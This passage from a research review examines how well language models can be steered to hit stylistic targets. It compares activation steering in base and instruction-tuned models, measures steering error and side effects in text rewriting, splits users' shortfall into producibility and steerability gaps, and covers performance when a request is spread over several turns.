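Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version addresses the question more directly, because the two differ in how well they follow instructions. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Shengjie Xu (2026) compared seven such pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The target behavior was explaining with an analogy instead of a literal description.

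Xu first recorded each model's activations on prompts that asked for analogies and on prompts that asked for literal explanations. The difference between the two averages is a vector $v$, the "analogy direction". Xu then gave the model a literal prompt and added the vector to its activations $x$ at one layer, with strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A judge model rated the resulting explanations from 1 to 5 on the quality of their analogy, their fluency and whether they addressed the question. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each steered model.

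| Pair | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 |

Xu extracted an analogy direction from every base model, but adding it to the Gemma base models produced no useful analogies. Adding it worked much better in the Qwen base models, whose developers had mixed instruction data into base training, while Gemma's developers had not. Xu concludes that exposure to instructions teaches a model to use a direction it already has. If so, instruction training improves steerability by making existing abilities easier to use.

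However, the scoring exaggerates the contrast. Gemma's base models hardly answer questions, and got about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing them. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, even a perfect analogy in perfect prose would then score only 2.4. Much of the difference also existed before steering, since the tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 3.22 on the test questions without the vector and 3.94 with it. Xu acknowledges that the Gemma results can't fully separate a failure to use the analogy direction from a general inability to respond to requests.

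The Qwen pairs are more informative, because their base models can follow instructions. The differences between base and tuned models are smaller in these pairs, as Xu's explanation predicts. But the three families differ in many ways besides their exposure to instructions, and the study covers only one feature of style. The near-tie for Qwen-2.5-14B is also uncertain, since the tuned model scored 3.78 on the separate test questions.

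A second study, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), found a similar pattern when steering a model's choice of tool. Activation steering generally worked better on instruction-tuned Gemma models than on base models. Among models with more than 270 million parameters, the advantage was smallest at 27 billion, where base models sometimes matched their tuned versions.

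Macocco and colleagues found the opposite. They tested base and tuned versions of three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3-3B, using 60 concepts and general prompts such as "Tell a story". Activation steering made the base models write about the concept, often repetitively, but usually had no apparent effect on the tuned models. When prompted to imagine a world, a tuned model gave a better response than its base version but left out the concept.

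This conflict comes partly from how the studies score their results. Xu's harmonic mean gives a base model a lower score if it fails to answer the question, while Macocco and colleagues score the concept separately. Xu also searched for the best layer in each model, whereas Macocco and colleagues altered many layers at once. Macocco and colleagues' result also suggests that better instruction-following could reduce steerability, because a model that follows its written prompt closely may respond less to other influences. This matters less for steering by prompt, because the steering request is part of the text that the model follows.

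Instruction tuning can also help and harm the same ability. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how groups' answers would be split in surveys and behavioural experiments. Tuning improved the predictions for questions on which most people agreed and worsened them for questions that split opinion. In their analysis, tuning helps by improving instruction-following and harms by concentrating probability on fewer answers. So a tuned model may follow a request to represent a divided group better than its base version does, but still describe the group as too uniform.

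### Models scored on both kinds of test

No published study appears to report a correlation between IFEval or IFBench scores and steering error. The closest figure is from Hu and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.79 between eight models' IFEval scores and their group-prediction scores.

The correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was even higher than the one with IFEval, at 0.94, so both figures could arise because some models are better at everything. If IFEval and MMLU-Pro scores correlated at about 0.84 in these eight models, adjusting for MMLU-Pro would completely remove the link with IFEval. Size is another likely common cause, since larger models were also easier to steer toward particular values in *CLASH* (2025). Predicting how a group will answer is also only loosely related to producing the text that one user wants.

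In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on IFEval and several steering tasks. They don't report a correlation between the two, but their scores are enough to calculate one. To test personas, they used Miehling and colleagues' test with a single statement describing the persona. To test reading level, they asked each model to write like someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25 and measured how many school grades the text was from the target. They also asked each model to answer mathematics questions as a weak student would, so lower accuracy is better.

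| Model | IFEval, strict (%) | Persona shift (0 to 1) | Reading-level error (grades) | Accuracy as weak student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 0.60 | 2.80 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 91.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 0.76 | 2.74 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 0.76 | 1.66 | 43.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 0.83 | 3.13 | 19.0 |

IFEval scores correlate at 0.91 with persona shift and at −0.05 with reading-level error. Models that followed more constraints shifted more when given a persona, but came no closer to a requested reading level. Reading-level error is the better guide to steerability as this report uses the term, because it measures distance from a target and persona shift does not. However, reading-level error covers only one attribute.

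With five models, both figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.91 runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. The weak-student results show how such a small sample can mislead. Across all five models, those with higher IFEval scores imitate a weak student better (the correlation between IFEval score and accuracy is −0.92), but among the three Qwen models, those with higher scores do it worse. The overall correlation comes from the difference between the Qwen models and the other two, which could have many causes.

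Two of these models also appear in SteerEval, which allows another rough check. Llama-3.1-8B scored eight points higher than Qwen-2.5-7B on IFEval. With a plain prompt, both averaged 2.90 across SteerEval's domains and levels. With three examples in the prompt, Llama scored slightly higher, at 3.35 against 3.24.

Dong and colleagues also did something closer to an experiment, by changing how strongly the same model responds to its prompt. As a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Their method calculates these scores twice, once with the user's system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then exaggerates the difference:

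$$z = z_{\text{custom}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{custom}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual, and at higher values the custom prompt has more influence. The model's weights don't change, so differences in size or training can't explain the results.

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 improved every measure in the table for all five models. IFEval scores rose by between 1.1 and 8.5 points, personas shifted answers further, reading levels came closer to their targets, and imitations of weak students became more convincing. This is the best evidence that instruction-following and steerability share a cause, since making a model more responsive to its prompt improved both.

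At $\alpha = 2$, persona shift increased again in all five models, but IFEval scores fell below their starting point in four of them. Dong and colleagues suggest that formatting instructions need only a small push because they fit the model's usual behaviour, whereas departing from that behaviour takes a stronger one. For Qwen-2.5-14B, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut the reading-level error from 2.09 to 1.78 grades and, as intended, lowered accuracy in the weak-student role from 31.5% to 11.0%. But its IFEval score dropped by seven points, and its accuracy in the strong-student role also fell, from 90.0% to 75.5%.

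## Overshoot and side effects when a model rewrites text

Dong and colleagues' reading-level test covered one attribute. Chang and colleagues measured four attributes of every rewrite, so their results also show what else changed in the text.

### Placing a request and its result in the same space

The framework starts with a goal-space, in which each axis is a measurable attribute of text and runs from 0 to 1. Every request then involves three points. The source text is at $z_0$, the user's target is at $z^*$, and the model's output is at $\hat z$. If the user wants an attribute to stay as it is, the target has the same value on that axis as the source. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the target:

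$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

For example, in a goal-space with only two axes, reading difficulty and formality, a source text might be at (0.3, 0.3). The user wants it to be harder to read but no more formal, and sets the target at (0.7, 0.3). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.1 short of the target on difficulty and 0.3 past it on formality, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.316$.

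On the scales Chang and colleagues used, this text has gone from a US school grade of about 5.8 to about 8.9, when the user wanted 9.9. A yes-or-no check of the kind IFEval uses would pass it because it is harder to read than before. The same check would pass a text exactly on target and one at (1, 1), which is far too difficult and far too formal.

Of the two parts of this error, miscalibration lies along the requested change and orthogonality lies at right angles to it. Write $e = z^* - \hat z$ for the error, and $u$ for a vector of length 1 that points from the source to the target. Then

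$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e - (e \cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

In the example, the user wanted difficulty to rise by 0.4 and the model stopped 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Overshooting by 0.1 would give the same score. The sideways error is 0.3, all of it in formality. The text moved $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.424$ in total, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.424 ≈ 0.707.

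Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the change the user wanted and the change she got. A score of 0 means the text moved exactly along the requested line, 0.707 means it moved 45 degrees off that line, and 1 means it moved at right angles to it. A model that did exactly the opposite of the request would also score 0, but its miscalibration would be above 1.

### How the researchers built their requests

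Any set of measurable attributes can form a goal-space. Chang and colleagues chose four that a fixed formula can compute, because a language model judge would add its own errors to the steering error. They collected 8,303 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, English novels and TV episode recaps, and scaled each axis so that the middle 95% of those texts fall between 0 and 1. The table gives the resulting ranges, and its last column converts a change of 0.2 back into ordinary units.

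| Attribute | What the formula uses | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | A change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (Flesch-Kincaid grade) | Words per sentence, syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 | 2.0 grades |
| Formality (Heylighen-Dewaele score) | Share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 | 5.7 points |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | How many words the text runs, on average, before repetition sets in | 44.8 | 128.5 | 16.7 words |
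| Length | Word count | 78 | 1,509 | 286 words |

From this collection they drew 64 source texts, favouring unusual ones so that the sample spread more evenly over goal-space. Each text got 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal changes three of the four attributes, picked at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7 in either direction, and leaves the fourth unchanged.

A template turned each goal into a prompt, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no adverb for those in between. The standard prompt, shown in Chang and colleagues' appendix, also instructed the model not to change anything else, "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural or otherwise awkward". So a model that altered the fourth attribute broke an explicit instruction as well as missing the user's goal, and none of IFEval's programs would detect that violation.

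A model could also get a good score by writing an unrelated text with the right sentence length and vocabulary. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model check whether each rewrite told the same story as its source, and they reviewed every rewrite it flagged. They discarded at most 24 of the 2,048 rewrites for any model.

### Results for models from 2024 and 2025

The researchers tested 16 models: six from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini), five Llama models from versions 3 to 3.3, two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and three Qwen3 models, which they ran with and without step-by-step thinking.

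Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Picking a random level for each attribute gave 0.770. A model that returned every text unchanged would have an error of around 0.65, judging by how the probe draws its goals. By that estimate, Llama-3.3-70B removed only about 30% of the error it started with.

Miscalibration fell with size, from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, reached 0.353. Across the three models, the typical error in the amount of change fell from two thirds to about one third of what the user wanted.

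Orthogonality improved much less, from 0.816 for Llama-3-8B to 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. The typical rewrite was 55 degrees off course with the smaller model and 46 with the larger one. A random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91. The other model families, including the models that reason before answering, showed similar trends.

Miscalibration and orthogonality can both fall while the steering error stays the same. Suppose one model moves a text by 0.40 with an orthogonality of 0.816, and a second model moves it by 0.54 with an orthogonality of 0.718. The second model's direction is closer to the one requested, but its sideways error is larger, at 0.39 against 0.33, because it changed the text more. Steering error is the relevant score for a user who cares how far the text has drifted from what she wanted.

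These results fit the idea that only some progress carries over. Lengthening a text on request is close to ordinary instruction-following, and models improved at making the right amount of change. They improved least at keeping the other attributes unchanged. But Chang and colleagues report no instruction-following scores for the 16 models, so the pattern is only indirect evidence about how the two abilities relate.

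### Requests that go against the usual pattern

Some side effects have a consistent direction, such as Llama-3.3-70B's shift toward formality. When Chang and colleagues plotted these rewrites, texts that started out simple and informal became harder to read and more formal. The shift was weaker for texts that were already hard to read. Each prompt also asked for a new length and level of lexical diversity, since the probe always changes three attributes, and those requests may have contributed to the shift.

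The link between difficulty and formality helps a user who wants to move both in the same direction. The researchers compared requests that moved the two in the same direction with requests that moved them in opposite directions. Llama-3.3-70B's steering error was 0.404 on the first kind and 0.535 on the second. GPT-4.1, the larger DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B also did worse on the second kind.

In one of the appendix's sample rewrites, the prompt asks Llama-3.1-8B to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. The post begins "well this happened last night past midnight", and the model wrote "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight." The formality score rose from 41.2 to 64.0, as the user wanted, but the reading grade also rose, from 6.0 to 13.2, when it should have fallen.

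The prompt specified which way to change reading difficulty, and the model changed it the other way. This differs from changing something the user never mentioned. Checking only whether the text became more formal would hide the error, and so would averaging over typical requests if most of them asked for combinations of changes the model already tends to make. An instruction-following test that checked both requirements would have caught it.

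The model also changed a detail in the post that none of the four axes measures. The writer calls one of the people at the party "the girl i like", but in the model's version she is just an acquaintance from high school. The researchers' filter checks only whether the two texts broadly describe the same events, so a rewrite can lose details like this without affecting its steering error.

### Rewording the prompt and trying again

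The prompts may be partly at fault if a better prompt would get the model to produce what the user wants. Chang and colleagues tried ten prompting strategies on Llama-3.1-8B. Some had the model propose specific edits before rewriting, some listed edits for it to make, and some expressed the request on a scale from 1 to 10. They tested most strategies both with and without the sentence that forbids other changes.

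The best of these strategies, which added specific edits and dropped the sentence about other changes, reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. That sentence seems to make the model edit more cautiously. Including it improved orthogonality somewhat, but left the requested changes further from the right size. Under every strategy, orthogonality stayed closer to 1 than to 0.

The researchers conclude that prompt engineering is ineffective against side effects, but their own example suggests a narrower conclusion. The prompt in their appendix is meant to make a text longer and more formal, with less diverse language, which means reading difficulty should stay the same. But one suggested edit is to "combine shorter sentences into longer ones", which directly raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Another is to replace vague words with more specific ones, which may well increase the diversity the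 user wanted to reduce.

Llama-3.1-8B itself gave these suggestions in its answers to an earlier prompt. The experiment therefore shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can't prevent its side effects by following its own suggestions. A person who knew how the formulas worked could write a much better prompt, such as one asking for more nouns and fewer pronouns in sentences of the same length. A larger model might also make better use of the advice, but the researchers tried the strategies only on the small one.

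Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence of what the model can do. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model writes $N$ versions of the text and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B's median error fell to 0.404, lower than that of any of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1, in a single attempt. Its median orthogonality of 0.673 was also better than Llama-3.3-70B's 0.718 in one attempt.

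So the small model can produce texts that are closer to the target than what it usually writes, but it rarely does. The researchers went up to 128 attempts, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Going from 4 to 128 attempts takes five doublings, so the median error at 128 must still have been at least about 0.25.

The number of attempts needed rises quickly when good responses are rare. If one response in 50 is good enough, four attempts have about an 8% chance of including one, and 128 attempts have about a 92% chance. The user would also have to recognise the good response by reading the drafts and judging them by eye, whereas the program that picked the best one had the exact target and computed each text's distance from it.

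Selection makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the program chose texts by the same score that the researchers then reported. Some of the chosen texts may have scored well only because of their syllable counts. Still, the model sometimes produces better texts, so a lack of ability can't fully explain the errors. Because good outputs were rare, the researchers trained a model directly on steering error, which reduced the error but didn't eliminate side effects.

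### Whether the results show that models aren't steerable

Chang and colleagues state in the heading of their main results that large language models are not steerable. That conclusion follows only if the targets can be reached, the errors matter to a reader, and the scores reflect what the model did rather than how the researchers set up the measurement.

The researchers assume that every target is reachable once they exclude requests that would push an attribute outside its range. This is plausible for combinations of reading difficulty and formality, since the two formulas use different features of the text. The Reddit post also provides a direct demonstration. The version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on steering error rewrote it at a reading grade of 5.8 with a formality score of 53.7, making it slightly easier to read and considerably more formal. A preliminary study in their appendix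 also suggests that the link between attributes comes from the models.

It's less clear that a good rewrite always exists when three attributes must change and a fourth must stay the same. For example, it may be hard for anyone to cut a long text to a fraction of its length while keeping its vocabulary exactly as repetitive as before. The researchers didn't ask human editors to attempt the same requests, so we can't know whether an error of 0.45 is poor or whether a careful editor would also end up at 0.3.

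The results also depend on the choice of goals. When the researchers drew source texts at their natural frequency instead of spreading them evenly, the scores got slightly worse, so a few strange texts don't explain the results. But the goals still covered all combinations equally, so this check doesn't show how models would do on the mix of requests that people really make. Judging by the 0.404 for requests that follow the current, they would do somewhat better on that mix, though not well.

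People also don't care equally about the four attributes. The researchers searched logs of real conversations and found users asking for changes to each one. They list ten or more conversations each for length, formality and reading level, but only four for lexical diversity, which they found by searching for the word "repetitive". The steering error weights misses on lexical diversity and length equally.

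The least tested part of the argument is whether readers would notice the changes. Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare source texts with their rewrites and pick which was longer, more formal, harder to read and more varied in wording. Its answers matched the formulas 84% of the time for length, 73% for formality and reading difficulty, and 67% for lexical diversity, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the model misjudged even length about one time in six, its disagreements on formality partly reflect its own mistakes. It judged only the direction of each change, not the size, and the study did not include human readers.

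Another sample rewrite suggests that readability scores can differ from how hard readers find a text. The prompt asked for a much more informal version of a newspaper article about a singer. The trained model's text starts "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now" and continues as one very long sentence. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 12.6, up from 9.9 for the newspaper's version, because the formula gives longer sentences a higher grade. The researchers record this as a side effect on reading difficulty, though most readers would probably find the chatty version no harder.

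The formulas can also miss changes because they count anything beyond the ends of a scale as 0 or 1. A text at grade 18 gets the same value as one at grade 12.9, so a model that far overshoots when rewriting an already difficult text receives no extra penalty. Errors like this, and the lost detail in the Reddit post, mean the reported scores are too lenient in some respects and too harsh in others.

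Vague wording explains part of the error, mostly in miscalibration. The word "slightly" doesn't specify that a change should be less than a fifth of the scale. To allow for this, the researchers sorted the requested and actual changes into bands, with boundaries at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in each direction, before computing the scores. If the goal was to raise formality by 0.12 and the model raised it by 0.18, both changes count as slight. The researchers also say that the vague wording may make the larger models' miscalibration acceptable.

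The bands suit length less well, because they are fixed amounts on a scale that covers more than 1,400 words. If a source text has 200 words and the prompt asks for a "longer" version, with no adverb, the result should have about 490 to 920 words. A model that doubles the text to 400 words has done what most people would mean by the request, but the probe counts the change as only slight. The same band is much more sensible when the source text is long.

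Replacing the adverbs in the prompt with a scale of 1 to 10 improved the scores only slightly. This is a limited check, because the prompt still doesn't specify which formula the number refers to. But ambiguity in "slightly" or "much" can't explain why a text that should have become easier to read became harder, or why an attribute changed at all when the prompt said to leave it alone.

Because orthogonality is normalised, it depends only on the angle and can make trivial changes look serious. In the two-axis example, an output at (0.32, 0.32) would have an orthogonality of 0.707, the same as the output at (0.6, 0.6), although its formality has barely changed. The bands could make this worse because one boundary is at exactly 0, so a shift of 0.01 in formality falls in the same band as a shift of 0.19.

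A rough check using the steering error, which isn't normalised, shows that the sideways movement is too large to be only an effect of dividing by small numbers. A typical request in the probe asks for a total change of around 0.65, so Llama-3.3-70B's miscalibration of 0.353 means an error of about 0.23 along the requested line. Its total steering error is 0.452, so the sideways error has to be about 0.39. Medians don't combine exactly, and the bands make the figures less precise still, but 0.39 is more than a third of the distance between a very casual text and a very formal one.

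It's less certain how much of that movement is true side effects. Suppose a user asks for a text to be harder, more formal and longer, by 0.3 each, and the model makes it harder and more formal by exactly that much but leaves the length alone. The model hasn't changed anything the user wanted to keep, yet its orthogonality is 0.577, because making the requested changes in the wrong proportions also counts as sideways movement. In the main probe, with three requested attributes and only one to preserve, much of the measured orthogonality could come from wrong proportions.

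For their training experiment, Chang and colleagues also built a smaller probe in which this can't happen. It has two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and nearly all its requests change just one of them. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B had few side effects on this probe (a mean orthogonality of only 0.147), mainly because it didn't make the requested changes. It returned the source text word for word in 13.2% of cases, and its mean miscalibration was 0.986, about what a model would score for doing nothing.

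Calling the models "not steerable" therefore goes further than the evidence. The results show that, with a single prompt, models from 2024 and 2025 missed targets that combined several attributes by a wide margin, and by more when the combination was unusual. Every test stopped after one reply. A user who got back a text about an incident that had transpired could reply that it was now too difficult, and the probe doesn't measure whether the second attempt would be better.

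The published scores also include no models released after April 2025, when GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 appeared, and those models are now far behind the best available. Researchers can test newer models with the probe's open-source code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*. Its developers have also tried it on Gemma 3, Phi 4 and Mistral 3 but list no scores for them. The code accepts custom attributes, so someone could replace the Flesch-Kincaid grade with a measure that human readers agree with and see how much of the error remains.

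## Whether users can get an output the model is able to produce

By sampling repeatedly, Chang and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes write a better text than the one a user usually gets. Vafa and colleagues built a framework around this difference, separating what a model can produce from how hard it is to steer the model to the best of those outputs.

### Splitting the shortfall in two

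Suppose a user wants a verse for a birthday card. Let $X$ be the set of all possible verses, and let $S$ be the model's producible set, which contains every verse it is able to generate. The reward $r(x)$ measures how well verse $x$ suits her, and $h$ is the verse she ends up with after prompting. Write $r^*_X$ for the reward of the best verse in $X$, and $r^*_S$ for the reward of the best verse in $S$. Her shortfall is $r^*_X - r(h)$. Subtracting $r^*_S$ and adding it back splits the shortfall into two parts:

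$$r^*_X - r(h) \;=\; \underbrace{\left(r^*_X - r^*_S\right)}_{\text{producibility gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(r^*_S - r(h)\right)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Neither part can be negative, because $S$ lies inside $X$ and $h$ lies inside $S$. If the best possible verse would score 10, the best one the model can write would score 9, and the user gets one that scores 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A model with a wider range could remove at most one point of the user's five-point shortfall. To recover the other four, she needs a better prompt or a model that responds better to the same prompt.

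The steerability gap is hard to measure directly, since $r$ exists only in the user's head and nobody can search the whole of $S$. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling an output $x_g$ from the model, showing it to a user, and asking her to make the same model reproduce it. Her reward is now the negative of the distance $d$ between her result and the goal, as other people judge it:

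$$r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$$

An exact copy gets the highest possible reward, 0. The model has already produced $x_g$, so the highest reward within $S$ is also 0. The producibility gap is therefore 0, and the whole shortfall, $d(x_g, h)$, is the steerability gap.

A small steerability gap doesn't make a model useful. If a model answers every request with the same birthday verse, its producible set contains only that verse. Every user therefore gets the best output the model can produce, and the steerability gap is always zero. The model is perfectly steerable by this definition, but useless to anyone who wants a different verse. It would also pass the reproduction test, because the sampled goal would be that same verse.

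Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, an image model whose output depends on the prompt and on a random number called a seed. When they restricted the model to a single seed, the images people made with it came closer to their goals, but the model could no longer match images from other models as closely.

The same tradeoff complicates comparisons of a language model before and after training. If training narrows the range of the model's outputs, the goals sampled from it become more alike and probably easier to reach. The model's score could then rise even though a user with an unusual goal is worse off. A fair comparison would give both versions the same goals, or report both gaps.

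The producible set $S$ is also less clear-cut for language models than the formula suggests. A model that samples its words at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle $S$ contains nearly everything. Sampling the goals limits the test to texts the model writes in response to ordinary prompts, so it provides little evidence about rarer texts.

### The headline study

In their language-model study, Vafa and colleagues had each of five models rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone, and used the rewrites as goals. The 62 participants saw the original headline and the goal, and had five attempts to prompt the model to turn the original into the goal. They could not use words that appeared only in the goal, so that they could not just tell the model to repeat it. The study covered 118 goal headlines, and 70 other people rated the results.

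The raters were very satisfied with 17% of the headlines, and preferred the last attempt to the first only about half the time. The table gives the results for each model, with average ratings on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied).

| Model | Average rating | Very satisfied | Last attempt closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.59 | 21% | 45% |
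| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 2.48 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 17% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.48 | 19% | 42% |

The average ratings are halfway between "somewhat unsatisfied" and "somewhat satisfied", so the result is less bad than the 17% figure alone makes it look. The averages are too close together to rank the models, since each has a standard error of 0.06 to 0.08. Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than the earlier Gemini 1.5 Flash, but one pair of versions is weak evidence about whether updates help. The study doesn't report instruction-following scores for comparison.

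### Whether the word ban makes the task artificial

One participant had to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant, who could not use the words "Sopranos", "Michael" or "analysis", asked for something like a sceptical scientific article and got "Recent Analysis Suggests Novel Patterns in Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", which is already fairly close to the target.

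In the second prompt, the participant asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, apparently as a hint at "Sopranos". The model responded with a headline about "High Notes of Heredity". Two attempts later it used the word "Sopranos", but the fifth and final headline was "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character". That headline mentions neither "Sopranos" nor critical analysis, and is arguably further from the goal than the first.

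A user who actually wanted this headline would have typed "mention the Sopranos", and any of the five models could have done it, so the ban must account for some of the low ratings. But without the ban, participants could paste in the goal, and the study would measure copying. The ban simulates a common situation in which a person would recognise the right wording but can't supply it. It works reasonably well for tone and phrasing, but is too strict for names and facts, which users normally know.

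Vafa and colleagues' larger study, of image models, had no word ban because participants couldn't paste a picture into a text prompt. The 277 participants tried to reproduce 554 images using ten text-to-image models. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. In 62% of cases, they judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first. People can therefore get poor results even without a word ban, although a picture contains far more detail than a headline.

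The image study also suggests that much of the users' improvement came from trying several times. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite users' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the images. When GPT-4o made as many attempts as the users, its best rewrites achieved 52% of the users' improvement.

### Unclear prompts and unfollowed prompts

A user can fail to get the output she wants because her prompt doesn't fully describe it, or because the model doesn't follow the prompt. Better instruction-following directly helps only with the second problem. If most failures come from what prompts leave out, a model could follow every prompt perfectly and still be hard to steer.

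To look for failures on the model's side, Vafa and colleagues showed people prompts from the image study, each with two pictures: the goal image and the image the model had made from the prompt. In 54% of cases, people judged that the user's first prompt described the goal image better than the model's image. In these cases, the model was able to make the goal image but made one that fit the prompt less well.

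The 54% is not a failure rate, however, because people have to choose more or less at random when a prompt is so vague that both pictures fit it. If all the prompts were that vague, the figure would be near 50% even if the model had followed every one. The figure for users' fifth prompts is 62%, which is harder to attribute to guessing. Image models evidently did fail to follow adequate descriptions, but the comparison doesn't show how often.

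The headline study has no equivalent measure. Giving the participants' prompts to a human editor would be a useful control. If the editor's headlines satisfied raters no more often than the models' did, the problem would be the prompts. Without such a control, the best evidence about language models comes from experiments that keep the task fixed and vary how much of it the user states, or when.

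### Stating more of the goal

Yang and colleagues varied how many of a developer's 20 requirements appeared in the prompt. When the prompt stated only one, models met it 98.7% of the time. At that rate, almost all unmet requirements would be ones the prompt left out, and the obvious remedy is to state them all.

With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. If each requirement succeeds or fails independently, a developer who needs all 19 has a 78% chance of getting them at a rate of 98.7%, but only about a 5% chance at 85.0%. Failures probably cluster in practice, which would make the true chances higher, but listing every requirement in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will meet them all.

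Some of the requirements conflict, such as making a product description easy to skim while obeying other formatting rules, and no model could fully satisfy both. Success rates on other requirements fell sharply without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate for using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%, and Llama's for mentioning transport options dropped by 63.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute these drops to limited instruction-following.

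Gains in instruction-following are most likely to improve steerability when a request contains many requirements. A user who describes her goal more fully also gives the model more requirements to follow, so the extra detail helps less than it should. A model that could reliably follow 20 requirements at once would let her describe a much more specific outcome.

A user can instead say less and hope that the model fills in the rest correctly. More capable models seem to be better at this. The reasoning model o3-mini met 44.7% of unstated requirements almost every time, a higher share than Llama-3.3-70B. But how often models met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated. When developers updated a model, this rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones.

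Yang and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which a search program tests different subsets of the requirements and keeps the one that works best. The chosen prompts tend to leave out requirements the model meets without being told. For Llama-3.3-70B, the method improved accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. It needs a full list of requirements and an automatic check for each, so it suits a developer with a settled specification better than someone still working out what they want.

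### Revealing the goal over several turns

People who don't yet know exactly what they want often start with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tests this with 600 complete instructions for writing code, database queries, tool calls, answers to mathematics problems, table captions and summaries. The researchers split each instruction into pieces, and a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini revealed at most one piece per turn.

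One of the mathematics problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. A model that gives an answer after the first message has to make up all three.

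Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower in conversations that split the instruction across messages than with the complete instruction. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their performance with the complete instruction. The pieces therefore contained enough information, and the models could use it when they received it all at once.

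The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. Performance at the 90th percentile of runs fell by only 16%, while the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112%. Most of the loss looks like what Vafa and colleagues call a steerability gap, because the model can usually still produce a good answer but the user can't count on getting it.

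The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. They fill in missing details with assumptions, then rely too heavily on their earlier answers when the user supplies the real details. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their responses were 33% longer on average, and longer responses tend to contain more assumptions.

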